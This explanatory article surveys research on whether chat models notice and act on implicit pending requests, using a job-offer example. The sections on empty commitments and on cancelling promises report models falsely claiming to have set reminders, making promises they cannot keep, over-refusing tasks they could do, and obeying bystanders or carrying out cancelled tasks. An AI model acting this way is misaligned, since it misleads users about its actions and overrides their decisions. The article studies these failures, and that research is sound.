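# Whether chat models notice and act on implicit pending requests

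## What an implicit pending request is

An implicit pending request is something a user wants, or will want, from a chat model, but that the user does not ask for outright in the current message or the model cannot do yet. People often leave such requests open with each other. Someone says that a document is on its way, postpones a question, or mentions a fact that will matter next week, and expects the listener to keep track. Most tests of whether chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep track in the same way date from 2025 and 2026.

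Suppose a user tells a chat model about two job offers and wants help choosing. The user pastes in one contract and writes, "I'll send the second contract tonight. What does garden leave mean?" The visible question, meaning the explicit question or instruction in the user's latest message, is easy to answer. Garden leave is a period during which an employer keeps paying a departing employee to stay away from work. The user's first sentence is a cue, a set of words that reveals a pending request. It implies that the user will want a comparison when the second contract arrives. Later, without having sent that contract, the user asks for an email accepting the first offer. If the model only writes the email, it does what the user asked but may help the user turn down the better job without the comparison.

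The model has to do three separate things between the first message and the last. It has to notice the cue. It then has to hold the request, which means keeping it open and withholding the full answer until the missing information arrives. Finally, it has to act when the trigger comes, which is the later message or event that makes the request due. A model that fails to notice the cue explains garden leave and treats the rest of the message as small talk. A model that notices the cue but doesn't hold the request might answer prematurely by recommending the first job based on a single contract, or might lose track of the request after twenty messages about pensions and commuting. A model that fails to act writes the email without mentioning that only one contract has arrived, even though it could report this if the user asked.

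Everyone expected the second contract to be the trigger. The request for an acceptance email also makes the comparison due, because a comparison is of little use to someone who has already accepted. Writing the email is a competing request, which is an explicit task that arrives with the trigger and draws the model's attention.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes keeping a request in mind from acting on it. In its example, a user asks an AI agent to share some slides after approval. A later discussion about revisions may well bring the request to mind, but sharing the slides then would be a mistake. The request becomes due when the approval notice arrives, and the user should not have to repeat it. Once the agent has shared the slides, it should not act on the same request again.

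The memory system that Bei and colleagues built stores each pending intention as a record ⟨id, g, c, ω, P⟩. Here id is a label, g is the objective, c is an optional condition for acting on it, ω marks whether it applies once or repeatedly, and P is a list of pointers to the messages or events that support it. For the job offers, g would be a comparison of the two contracts, c the arrival of the second one, ω "once", and P a pointer to the user's first message. The record contains no action, because the system chooses one only when an opportunity arises. This is sensible in the job offers case, where the useful action turned out to be asking about the missing contract, which nobody could have planned on the first evening. The system also judges separately whether the user's objective has been met and whether the user has dropped it. If the user mentions having turned the second company down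 by phone, the request lapses, and it would be annoying for the model to keep asking for the contract.

### Four kinds of pending request

The example involves promised information. The user says that material will arrive later but does not say what the model should do with it. Even if the model understands what the user wants, it cannot carry out the task until the material arrives.

When a user postpones a question, they state the task and leave only the timing open, as in "Let's come back to the non-compete clause once I know the salary." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Speech Acts* describes Craige Roberts's model of conversation, in which speakers share a stock of accepted facts and an ordered set of open questions. Accepting a question obliges them to work towards an answer. Under this model, postponing a question moves it down the order without removing it, so a chat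 model that never returns to the non-compete clause has left an obligation unmet.

Sometimes a user mentions a fact without asking for anything, and the fact matters later. The user might mention a three-month notice period on Monday and on Thursday ask for a letter promising to start in two weeks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this pattern in *TriggerBench*. They describe it as a sequence C → T → A, where C is a constraint that the user mentions in passing, T is the trigger, and A is the model's intervention. Unrelated turns of conversation separate C from T. Their illustration is based on the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who left a cello in the trunk of a taxi in 1999. A user says early on that the cello is in the trunk, talks about other things, and then writes "I've arrived." The two statements together call for a reminder, although neither is alarming by itself. Zhang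 and colleagues point out that users rarely add "remind me" when they mention facts of this sort.

The last kind is a need that the user implies but never states. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) sorts indirect messages to chat models by what the user wants. "Will it rain tomorrow?" may come from someone planning the day, and is classed as information-seeking. "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a statement that works as a request for guidance, and is classed as direction-seeking. Other messages, such as "That was surprisingly fun", mainly express a feeling. In the job-offer conversation, the user might write, "The first company wants an answer by Friday and I keep going round in circles." The model already has the information it needs and doesn't have to wait for anything, so it could help at once. The need stays open only because the user has not put it as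 a question.

These kinds overlap, and one sentence can belong to more than one. "I'll send the second contract tonight" is promised information while everyone is waiting for the contract. By the time the user asks for the acceptance email, it has become a stated fact that matters now, like the cello in the trunk. A test of one kind therefore gives some evidence about the others, but a model could do well at remembering the cello and still give a verdict before the second contract arrives.

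### How a promise can be a request

On its face, the user's sentence about the second contract binds the user and nobody else. The philosopher John Searle offers a way to see how it can also ask something of the model. In a classification of speech acts, the things people do by saying something, Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), distinguishes five classes, of which two matter here. A directive is an attempt to get the hearer to do something. Orders and pleas are directives, and so are questions, since they try to get the hearer to speak. A commissive commits the speaker to some future course of action, as a promise does. Searle writes the two like this:

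- directive: ! ↑ W (H does A)
- commissive: C ↑ I (S does A)

The first sign in each line marks the type of act. W stands for wanting and I for intending, the attitudes that the speaker expresses; H is the hearer, S the speaker and A the action. The upward arrow in both lines means that the world is supposed to come to match the words. In a description, the words are supposed to match the world. Searle illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a cart from a list while a detective follows and writes down each item. The two lists end up identical, but the shopper's guides the shopping, while the detective's only records it. A model that misses the cue in effect treats the second contract as part of a description of the user's evening instead of as a request.

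"I'll send the second contract tonight" is a commissive in form, because it commits the user to sending the contract. It also carries a pending request, an unstated directive for the model to compare the two contracts. In *Indirect speech acts* (1979), Searle discusses speakers who mean what they say and also mean something more, such as someone who makes a request by saying "I want you to do it." The listener infers the further meaning by asking why the speaker would have said the sentence. A user has little reason to tell an adviser about a contract the adviser won't read, so the most likely explanation is that the user wants the model to compare the two documents and to wait until it has both before giving a verdict.

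That inference can go too far. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who asks a smoker, "Do you intend to quit?" The question may well show a hope that the smoker will quit, but that doesn't mean the speaker has suggested quitting. An indirect request needs an intention that the listener can reasonably recognise, and a hope explains the question just as well. The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further, arguing that supposed indirect speech acts are only signs of what the speaker hopes or wants. Mary Kate McGowan and colleagues have defended indirect speech acts against this argument. The dispute matters little for promised information, because the user has already asked for help in choosing and the promised contract is plainly part of that task. It matters more for needs that the user never states. A user who sighs about Friday's deadline may want a recommendation or may just be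 venting, and a model that treats every visible wish as an instruction will often do things the user didn't ask for.

### How a chat model takes its turns

A human adviser who had heard about the second contract could remember it at nine that evening and send a message. A chat model ordinarily cannot, because it produces text only when a message arrives. *Beyond the Turn-Based Game* (2024) explains that conversations go in turns because present models have to process a complete input message before they generate anything. There are exceptions, such as the real-time model from Thinking Machines that VentureBeat covers in *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* (2026), and a product can add a scheduler that starts the model at a set hour. Otherwise, the model cannot mention the missing contract until the user's next message, which may come after that evening and be about something else.

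When the model does run, it works from text. Developers reach a model through an API, an interface for programs. *Using the Messages API* describes Anthropic's interface as stateless, meaning that by default each request must include the entire conversation so far. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as independent of earlier ones. Both companies also offer to store the conversation so that an application can send only what is new, but the model still processes the earlier messages, and OpenAI charges for them as input every time. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", with special markers that show who wrote each message. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

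A person who intends to compare two contracts remembers the intention, but in the basic setup a chat model has only the transcript and must work out again with each new message that something in it is still outstanding. Some products make this easier. OpenAI lets certain models receive their own earlier reasoning again, and separate memory systems, like the one by Bei and colleagues, keep a list of what is pending. A model's context window also limits how many tokens fit into one call to the model, so when a conversation outgrows it, the application has to shorten or condense the older part. If the sentence about the second contract is lost, the model can't recover it from the text that remains.

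The model also normally has to reply to every message, so it can't just nod and wait as a person can. It has to wait by answering the question about garden leave and leaving the comparison alone. A reader who sees only that reply can't tell whether the model noticed the promise and rightly said no more or missed it altogether, and can find out only from a later message.

### Prospective and retrospective memory

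Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory, which is recalling an earlier fact when asked for it, from prospective memory, which is remembering, unprompted, to do something later. Knowing that the contract is missing takes the first, and bringing it up takes the second. *The Future Orientation of Past Memory* (2015) illustrates both with a naughty joke. Retelling it correctly takes retrospective memory, while remembering not to tell it in front of certain people takes prospective memory. So prospective memory includes remembering to keep quiet, as a model has to when it should not yet give its verdict.

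Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, tested the distinction in the laboratory. They asked younger and older adults to perform an action whenever a target event occurred, and gave the same people three tests of retrospective memory: short-term memory, free recall and recognition. The older adults did worse on the retrospective tests but not on the prospective one, and the researchers found no reliable relation between the two abilities in a regression analysis. However, Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, in the handbook chapter *Prospective Memory*, conclude from later studies that the two are related but distinct. Some overlap is expected, because anyone who remembers that there is something to do must also recall what it is and when to do it.

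Participants in the experiment work on a task that takes up their attention, and they have to interrupt it when the target appears. In one version, they decide whether strings of letters are real words and press a special key whenever they see a certain letter. In the job-offer conversation, the acceptance email corresponds to the word task because the model is working on it when the missing contract becomes relevant. The parallel is not exact, because the experimenter tells participants what to do and which event to watch for, whereas the user never tells the model to speak up if the second contract fails to arrive. The model has to form that intention on the user's behalf before it has anything to remember.

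Bayen and colleagues also distinguish tasks triggered by an event, such as buying bread when passing a bakery, from tasks due at a certain time, such as taking spaghetti off the stove after ten minutes. A chat model without a scheduler can do only event-triggered tasks, because messages are the only events that reach it.

Zhang and colleagues apply the two terms to chat models by ending the same conversation in two ways. In one version the user asks where the cello is, which calls for retrospective memory. In the other the user says only "I've arrived." In the job-offer example, the matching pair would be the question "Have I sent you both contracts?" and the request for the acceptance email. A model that answers the question correctly but writes the email without comment remembers the fact but fails to use it. Bayen and colleagues report that people, too, do not always act on a target event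 they have noticed, and that researchers have therefore proposed further stages in between, in which the person retrieves the intention and then fits it in with whatever they are already doing.

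## What a good reply does

After the user's first message about the job offers, a model could handle the missing contract in five ways. It could acknowledge the promise and wait, answer the visible question and note that the comparison is still open, give a provisional comparison with its assumptions marked, ask for the contract, or say nothing about it. Each is right in some conversations, and the choice depends first on whether answering the visible question requires the missing information.

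Garden leave means the same thing whatever the second contract contains, so the model should explain the term at once. It only has to decide whether to mention the comparison as well. If the user had asked "Which job should I take?", any firm answer would depend on the second contract, which the model has not read. The model would then have to wait, ask for the contract or answer provisionally.

Which of those is best depends on how much harm a wrong early answer could do. If the user wants to know what to look out for in the second contract, a provisional answer is safe because they will soon see whether it fits. Recommending that they accept the first job is riskier, as they may sign before the second contract arrives. But if the first company wants an answer by Friday and the other contract may not come in time, the model can make a recommendation that assumes the second contract matches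 the user's description, and name the clauses that would change its advice. It should put the assumption right next to the recommendation, since a user in a hurry may read no further.

Asking for the contract makes sense when the user seems to believe they have already sent it, or when the model can do nothing useful without it. A user who has just written "tonight" knows it is missing, so asking at once would be nagging. A user who gets a reminder after every question about pensions will learn to skip the reminders, including the one that matters.

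A rough rule is to remind the user of a pending request when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the user has overlooked it, L is what the user would lose by overlooking it, and c is the burden of an unneeded reminder. Just after the user's promise, p is close to zero. By the time the user asks for an acceptance email, p is much higher, the user may lose the better job, and an unneeded reminder would still add only about one sentence to read. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and people differ in how much unprompted help they like, but in this case p × L is so much larger than c that rough guesses are enough.

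### Four replies to the first message

Suppose the first contract contains a three-month garden leave clause. This would be a poor reply: "Garden leave means your employer pays you to stay at home during your notice period. Three months is reasonable and the salary is good, so I'd accept this offer." The explanation is correct, but the recommendation is a premature answer. The user may act on it and never send the second contract.

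The reply "I'll wait until I have both contracts before I comment on either" is weak. The model has noticed the cue but holds back too much, because nothing in the second contract could change what garden leave means. The user has to ask again, which wastes a message but does no other harm, so this reply is still better than a premature verdict.

A model could also just answer the question: "Your employer would keep paying you during your notice period but tell you not to come in. Under this contract that can last three months, and you couldn't start another job in the meantime." This is acceptable because it contains no verdict and the user doesn't need to hear that the second contract is missing. But the user can't tell whether the model will expect a comparison later.

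The good reply gives the same explanation and adds a sentence: "When you send the second contract, I'll compare the two, including how long each could keep you from starting elsewhere." This tells the user what will happen next and promises only what the model can do. It isn't a reminder, which the user doesn't need yet. It also states the pending request plainly in the transcript, which probably makes it easier for the model to pick up later. The good reply is only slightly better than the acceptable one, and someone who likes short answers might reasonably prefer the latter.

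### Four replies to the request for an email

The user now asks for an email accepting the first offer and still has not sent the second contract. The poor reply is a polished acceptance email with no comment, and the user may send it within a minute.

Replying "I can't write that until you've sent the second contract" is weak for a different reason. The user may have read that contract on their own or turned the other company down by phone, and which job to take is their choice anyway. But the user at least learns from a refusal what is missing and can insist, whereas they may never find out if the model writes the email without mentioning the missing contract.

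A fair reply is to ask first: "The second contract hasn't come through yet. Do you still want me to write the acceptance?" The user can correct the oversight or say they have decided. But a user who has decided must send another message to get an email the model could have written already.

The good reply begins, "You haven't sent me the second contract, so I haven't compared the offers. If you've already decided, here is the email," and then gives the complete draft. The note comes before the draft because a user may copy the email and stop reading there. A user who has already decided loses only a moment reading the note. If the model could send the email itself, asking first would be better, because an acceptance is hard to take back.

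### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The request for an acceptance email is one of these situations, because the user's instruction doesn't mention the missing contract.

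The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reproduces a passage from OpenAI on unstated intent. OpenAI argues that a model which follows instructions "only literally" fails people in cases they did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should instead raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can help them reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction "as a decision the user has already made". By this standard, writing the acceptance email without comment is too literal, and refusing takes a decision that belongs to the user.

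Mowshowitz summarises the advice on asking questions as covering the different readings of an ambiguous request where possible, and checking with the user when they might not endorse their request on reflection. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section on context, which says the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would be serious. The Spec's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases, which seems true of this one. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, whereas a user who asks for an acceptance email may simply have decided to accept.

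The section on context also gives a reason to avoid nagging. OpenAI writes that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available," a sentence Cornelißen quotes. The model has to weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated, misread, or shared with the wrong audience. In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. For the same reason, the note about the second contract belongs above the acceptance email, not in it. Cornelißen adds that preferences inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, which is another reason to write the email as well as comment on it.

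Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz says emphasizes character and virtue where the Spec sets rules of action. Under the constitution, one would ask what a conscientious adviser would do with the half-finished comparison. The answer would probably be much the same, since such an adviser would hardly write the acceptance without comment. Such documents describe what a company is aiming for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

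### Promising too much

The good reply to the first message would have been worse if it had ended, "I'll check in tonight to see whether the contract has come." That sounds attentive, but a model without a scheduler can't do it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the model's tools or runtime can carry out. Because such a promise is already empty when the model makes it, anyone who knows how the developer has set up the model can detect it from a single reply, whereas detecting a broken promise requires waiting to see what the model does.

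Tang and colleagues write a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. The debtor x owes the creditor y an action α within a time window δ once a condition φ holds, unless a release ρ cancels the debt. The commitment is empty if the model cannot do α when φ holds. In "I'll remind you tomorrow", φ is the arrival of a certain time, which does not start the model, so the model can keep the promise only if it has a scheduler and sets the reminder before its turn ends. In "once you send the file, I'll review it", φ is a message from the user, which does start the model. The model then needs no scheduler, but it must be able to read the file and still have the earlier conversation in its context. Tang and colleagues therefore report promises that depend on the user's next message separately from the rest.

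They distinguish three types of failure. A capability failure occurs when the model offers to do something it has no tool for, such as emailing the comparison when it has no access to email. A temporal failure occurs when the model promises to act at a time when it will not be running, such as checking in tonight. An agentive failure occurs when the model promises that somebody else will act, such as an employment lawyer calling, but has no way to pass on the request.

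Two related errors also count as failures in the study. One is the false action claim, in which a model writes "Reminder set" without setting one. The other is the unanchored promise, in which the model promises a reminder and has the right tool but never calls it. OpenAI's guidance partly addresses these errors. According to Cornelißen, a model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something when it doesn't know that it has. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also record that an August update to the Spec added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

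The benchmark contains 293 explicit requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." It therefore measures what models promise when asked, not whether they notice a cue. Ninety-three of the requests are for reminders and follow-ups. There are fifty each for watching for an event, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering something for the next conversation.

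Tang and colleagues ran the requests in five setups. In one, the model had no tools, and in another it had only basic ones such as a clock, a calculator and a document search. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasted between conversations, or a ticket system that reached human staff. The model played either a general assistant or a support agent for a utility company. In half the runs, its instructions also included a short paragraph describing what it could do after its turn.

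Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) produced 23,440 replies. As general assistants with no tools and no facts about their runtime, they failed in 45.9% of replies. They made empty commitments in 37.2% of all replies and false action claims in 8.7%. Qwen had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral the highest, at 59.7%. In another 41.2% of replies, the models openly declined or told users how to get the result themselves. The failure rate was 14.8% with a scheduler, 23.7% with tickets and 28.8% with memory. Across both roles, models without tools failed in 82.0% of replies to requests to remember something for next time. Tang and colleagues point out that "I'll remember" is the natural way to agree to such a request.

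OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies under the same conditions in which the small models failed in 45.9%. It openly deferred in 81.6%, and it made no false action claim in any of its 5,860 replies across the whole study. The comparison is imperfect, because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every reply, including its own, and it used a little reasoning while the small models had reasoning switched off. Two human annotators checked a sample of the small models' replies and found that GPT-6.1 Sol had judged them too harshly, often labelling an honest deferral or a clarifying question as an empty commitment. Tang and colleagues calculate that the small models' failure rate would still be at least 31.5% if every such disagreement were resolved in the models' favour, so a large gap remains.

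They then tried three fixes on the small models. The simplest is the paragraph of facts about the runtime. A "capability card" goes further and instructs the model to call the right tool or say plainly that it can't do the task. In the third, an automatic checker reads each finished reply, and the model rewrites any that fail. All three can cause over-refusal, in which the model declines a task it could have done. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

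| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A model with no tools can't act later, so it can't wrongly refuse to, and the card removes most failures without increasing over-refusal. Once the model has a scheduler, the card makes it decline reminders that it could have set. Checking and rewriting does better with a scheduler, although with the memory tool it raises over-refusal by 5.0 points. It also removes the false promise without setting the reminder, so the user gets an honest reply but still has to remember the rent. None of the fixes made models reliably use the scheduler when they had one.

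The models also behave differently enough that a single fix is unlikely to suit them all. Llama promised freely when it had no tools, but it also used a scheduler most often when it had one, in 77.1% of replies. Gemma and Qwen were more careful without tools, but still declined in 9.3% and 15.0% of replies, respectively, when they had a scheduler.

### How often users ask for later action

Tang and colleagues first looked for suitable requests in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real chatbot conversations. They used keyword filters and a language model to find candidates, but human reviewers rejected all of them. People asked the chatbots to produce text and hardly ever to do something later. The researchers instead took 114 requests from voice-assistant commands and 26 from customer support, and wrote templates for the other 153.

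This doesn't show that pending requests are rare, because the search covered only stand-alone requests that asked the chatbot to act later. It would have missed "I'll send the second contract tonight", a passing mention of a three-month notice period, or a question that a user postponed and expected to return to ten messages later. The WildChat logs also date from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants in them had no tools, and people who know that a chatbot can't remind them have little reason to ask. The finding does suggest that users of those assistants seldom made explicit requests for later action. It also means that the 45.9% is a failure rate for such requests, not for everyday chat.

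A separate count supports this. In a sample of 49,368 WildChat replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the checker's results implied 2.7 empty commitments per thousand. When people reviewed 49 of the flagged cases, they confirmed only seven. Most of the others were promises inside a story or email the user had asked for, or descriptions of what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply. After correcting for these false positives, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.39 per thousand. They expect empty commitments to matter more as people start asking assistants to remind them, monitor things and follow up.

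### Who may cancel a promise in a group chat

Suppose the user's partner is in the group chat and writes, "Don't bother comparing the two contracts." Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that the partner can't cancel the comparison. Only the person to whom the model made the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator's policy, has the right to cancel it. They call this right "standing", and it doesn't depend on rank. If the partner writes instead that the user no longer wants the comparison, that is only evidence of what the user has decided, and the model should ask the user.

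Wei and colleagues tested six models in scripted workplace chats. The assistant promises a colleague that it will do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and someone later cancels the request. When the colleague cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the task in 69% of runs. Typically, it acknowledged the cancellation and then did the task a few turns later.

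Larger models made the opposite mistake. Without a policy on who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after another colleague directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Some of this is forgetting or failing to finish the task, because the same models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. When the requester cancelled and a bystander then told the assistant to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the bystander in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

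The two mistakes seem to have different causes. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request led the larger models to check with the requester, but the smaller ones still carried out cancelled tasks. Those models needed a way to track which commitments were still open. When models kept their own written list of commitments, four of five stopped acting on cancelled ones. With the policy alone, 49% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna were fully correct, and adding the list raised that to 83%.

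## Waiting when more information is on the way

Waiting is probably easier to test than any other part of handling a pending request, because a researcher can give the model information in pieces and see when it commits to an answer. The earliest such tests predate ChatGPT, but involved waits of a few seconds.

### Predicting whether the user has finished

People who chat by text often spread one thought over several messages. *"Wait, I'm Still Talking!"* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a customer who writes to a theatre to say hello, then mentions wanting to take a foreign friend to a traditional Chinese opera, and only then asks what is on this weekend. A chatbot that replies to every message at once would start recommending operas before the customer had said which days they meant.

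An overlapping team, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Predict-then-Decide*, named this the wait-or-answer task. Companies usually got round the problem by making the chatbot pause for a fixed time before each reply. The team objected that a pause of three seconds is too short for some users and too long for others, and proposed to predict from the dialogue itself whether more was coming. Their program chooses

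Y = arg max P(y | X, T),

where X is the dialogue so far and T records who sent each message and where it falls within a turn. Y is 0 if the chatbot should wait and 1 if it should answer.

An ordinary text classifier can learn from examples whether to wait or answer, but it uses only the dialogue so far. The Imagine-then-Arbitrate model of Lin and colleagues also uses predictions of what comes next. One neural network, the user imaginator, learns to generate the user's next message, and another, the agent imaginator, learns to generate the agent's. An arbitrator then takes the dialogue and both predicted messages as input and selects the more plausible continuation. The chatbot waits if the arbitrator selects the user's message and answers if it selects the agent's.

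In the theatre chat, the user imaginator trains on the opera message followed by the question about the weekend. The agent imaginator trains on the question followed by the theatre's reply. Neither network learns to write the other side's messages, so once the customer has finished, the user imaginator tends to produce a message that fits badly, which helps the arbitrator detect that it's time to answer. Predict-then-Decide tests the same design, with different names for the parts, on more data.

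To get dialogues in which users split their messages, both teams cut up some of the longer user turns in existing collections. The right action was to wait after every piece except the last. On MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about topics such as restaurants and guesthouses, the language model BERT chose correctly in 80.8% of cases by itself and in 82.7% with the imagined messages. On everyday small talk, the figures were 78.7% and 79.4%. A program that always took the more common action would have scored 52% on MultiWOZ and 55% on small talk.

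Real customer-service chats were harder. In conversations from an online shop, the imagined messages raised BERT's accuracy from 69.5% to 72.0%, but always choosing the more common of the two actions would have been right 71% of the time. The gain was more convincing in chats about equipment repairs, where accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.1% and the more common action was right 64% of the time. Rules based on message length did worse than any of the trained models, with accuracy between 39% and 50% on the two collections.

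A program that always chose correctly between waiting and answering would still not solve the job-offer problem. The user who promises to send the second contract and asks about garden leave has finished typing, so the program should answer, but the wait-or-answer task doesn't cover what the answer should leave out.

### Letting the model decide when to speak

A modern language model can make the same decision without a separate classifier. In *Stephanie2*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for casual conversation that works in steps. At each step, the model writes down its thoughts, then either sends one short message or waits. It is prompted to work out who sent the last message and, if it was the other person, to consider whether to respond or let them continue. After sending a message, the model chooses again, so it can add another or stop.

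Stephanie2 also delays each message to imitate a person who thinks and types. The delay in seconds is

T = max(0, 0.02 × N_think + 0.2 × N_response − T_system),

where the two Ns count the characters in the model's thoughts and in its message, and T_system is the time the computer has already taken. For 300 characters of thought and a message of 40 characters, the delay is 6 + 8 = 14 seconds, less the computing time. The earlier version, Stephanie1, wrote several messages in one go and spaced them by length alone.

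Volunteers rated conversations with Stephanie2 at 3.83 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for the old version, with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model in both. With GPT-5.2, evaluators failed to identify the AI in 49.6% of cases, up from 36.1% with the old version. People also took longer between replies when they chatted with Stephanie2, 10.5 seconds on average instead of 6.5, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that it interrupts less. These measures concern how natural the chat seemed. The study did not score whether each wait was correct, so a chatbot could seem patient without tracking what it was waiting for.

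A model that decides to wait must also decide when to think again. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026), an October paper from a different group, proposes a queue of future actions that the model can revise as the conversation goes on. The two types of action are "Send", which stores a finished message to deliver after a short delay, and "Reconsider", which stores only a time to look at the conversation again and a reason for doing so. Suppose a user writes at 9:00 that they're nervous about an important interview tomorrow. The system might say nothing and schedule a Reconsider for 9:10. If the user adds at 9:05 that the company has cancelled the interview, the model takes this into account at 9:10 and doesn't offer advice on how to prepare.

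The same check applies to finished messages, which go out only if the model confirms them against the latest state of the conversation. Whenever it makes a decision, the model must confirm, change or cancel every action that has come due, so it can't overlook one. If the user sends a message while the model is still planning, the system discards the plan and starts again with the new message included.

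Yang uses this queue to distinguish deferring a reply from declining to reply. The system defers if the user has sent new messages, it shows none in return, and it adds a Reconsider to the queue linked to what the user said. Without that Reconsider, it has declined to respond. The user sees silence in both cases, but a developer can tell them apart by inspecting the queue. In the job-offer example, the model could explain garden leave and schedule a Reconsider for nine in the evening, so it could follow through on "I'll check in tonight." Yang has released a working prototype and illustrates it with a sample conversation, but reports no measurements, so it isn't known how often a model would schedule the right action.

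Timing matters more in spoken conversation, because some speech models listen and talk at the same time and could interrupt at any moment. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such models on eight conversational actions, including "Wait". To pass, a model has to stay silent while it is still the user's turn, for example during a pause. If it does, GPT-5.4 judges whether its later reply takes account of what the user went on to say. The median model stayed silent in 94.0% of cases, but the median rate of suitable replies among those cases was only about 59%, so silence is weak evidence that a model is keeping track of what the user says. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 99.8% for silence and 95.7% for suitable replies, while the open-source FLM-Audio stayed silent in 95.5% of cases but replied suitably in only 18.3% of them.

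### An instruction that arrives in pieces

In text chat, models have to reply even to messages that give them only part of a task. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects the quality of the final answer. They started with 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables, and summarising sets of documents. They then cut each instruction into pieces called shards. GPT-4o proposed the cuts, and the researchers checked and edited them.

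In one of the maths problems, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the sharded version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals the other facts one at a time. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, and will have to correct itself when the user mentions the melting.

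A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has access to all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. The system classifies each of the tested model's replies into one of seven categories, such as asking a question, discussing the problem, hedging between several answers, or attempting a full answer, and scores only the full attempts. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or there are no shards left to reveal. On a task with a right or wrong answer, an early wrong guess can therefore lower the score only by affecting later attempts.

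Two comparisons show how much of any loss comes from delivering the instruction in pieces. In both, the model gets a single message, containing either the original instruction or all the shards as a bulleted list. If splitting the instruction had destroyed information or made it confusing, the model would also do worse with the list than with the original.

Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, repeating each instruction ten times in each condition. With the bullet points, the models averaged 95.1% of their score with the original instruction. When the same pieces arrived turn by turn, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms, and every model got worse on every task. The size of the drop varied a lot across models and tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4 to 68.1 points on writing Python functions, but from 97.8 to 36.3 on calling software tools. The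 two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as far as the others.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Delivering the instruction in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points on average, so someone who sees a model handle a promised-document conversation well once has learned rather little.

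In a side experiment, the researchers cut 31 instructions into two to eight shards and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Even two shards made both models much less reliable. The job-offer example also involves two contracts, but there the user says that a second one is coming.

### Early answers and final scores

For the Python and maths tasks, Laban and Hayashi also grouped the conversations by how early the model first attempted a full answer. On the other four tasks, models mostly attempted a full answer in their first reply, so there was too little variation to study.

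| When the first full answer came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

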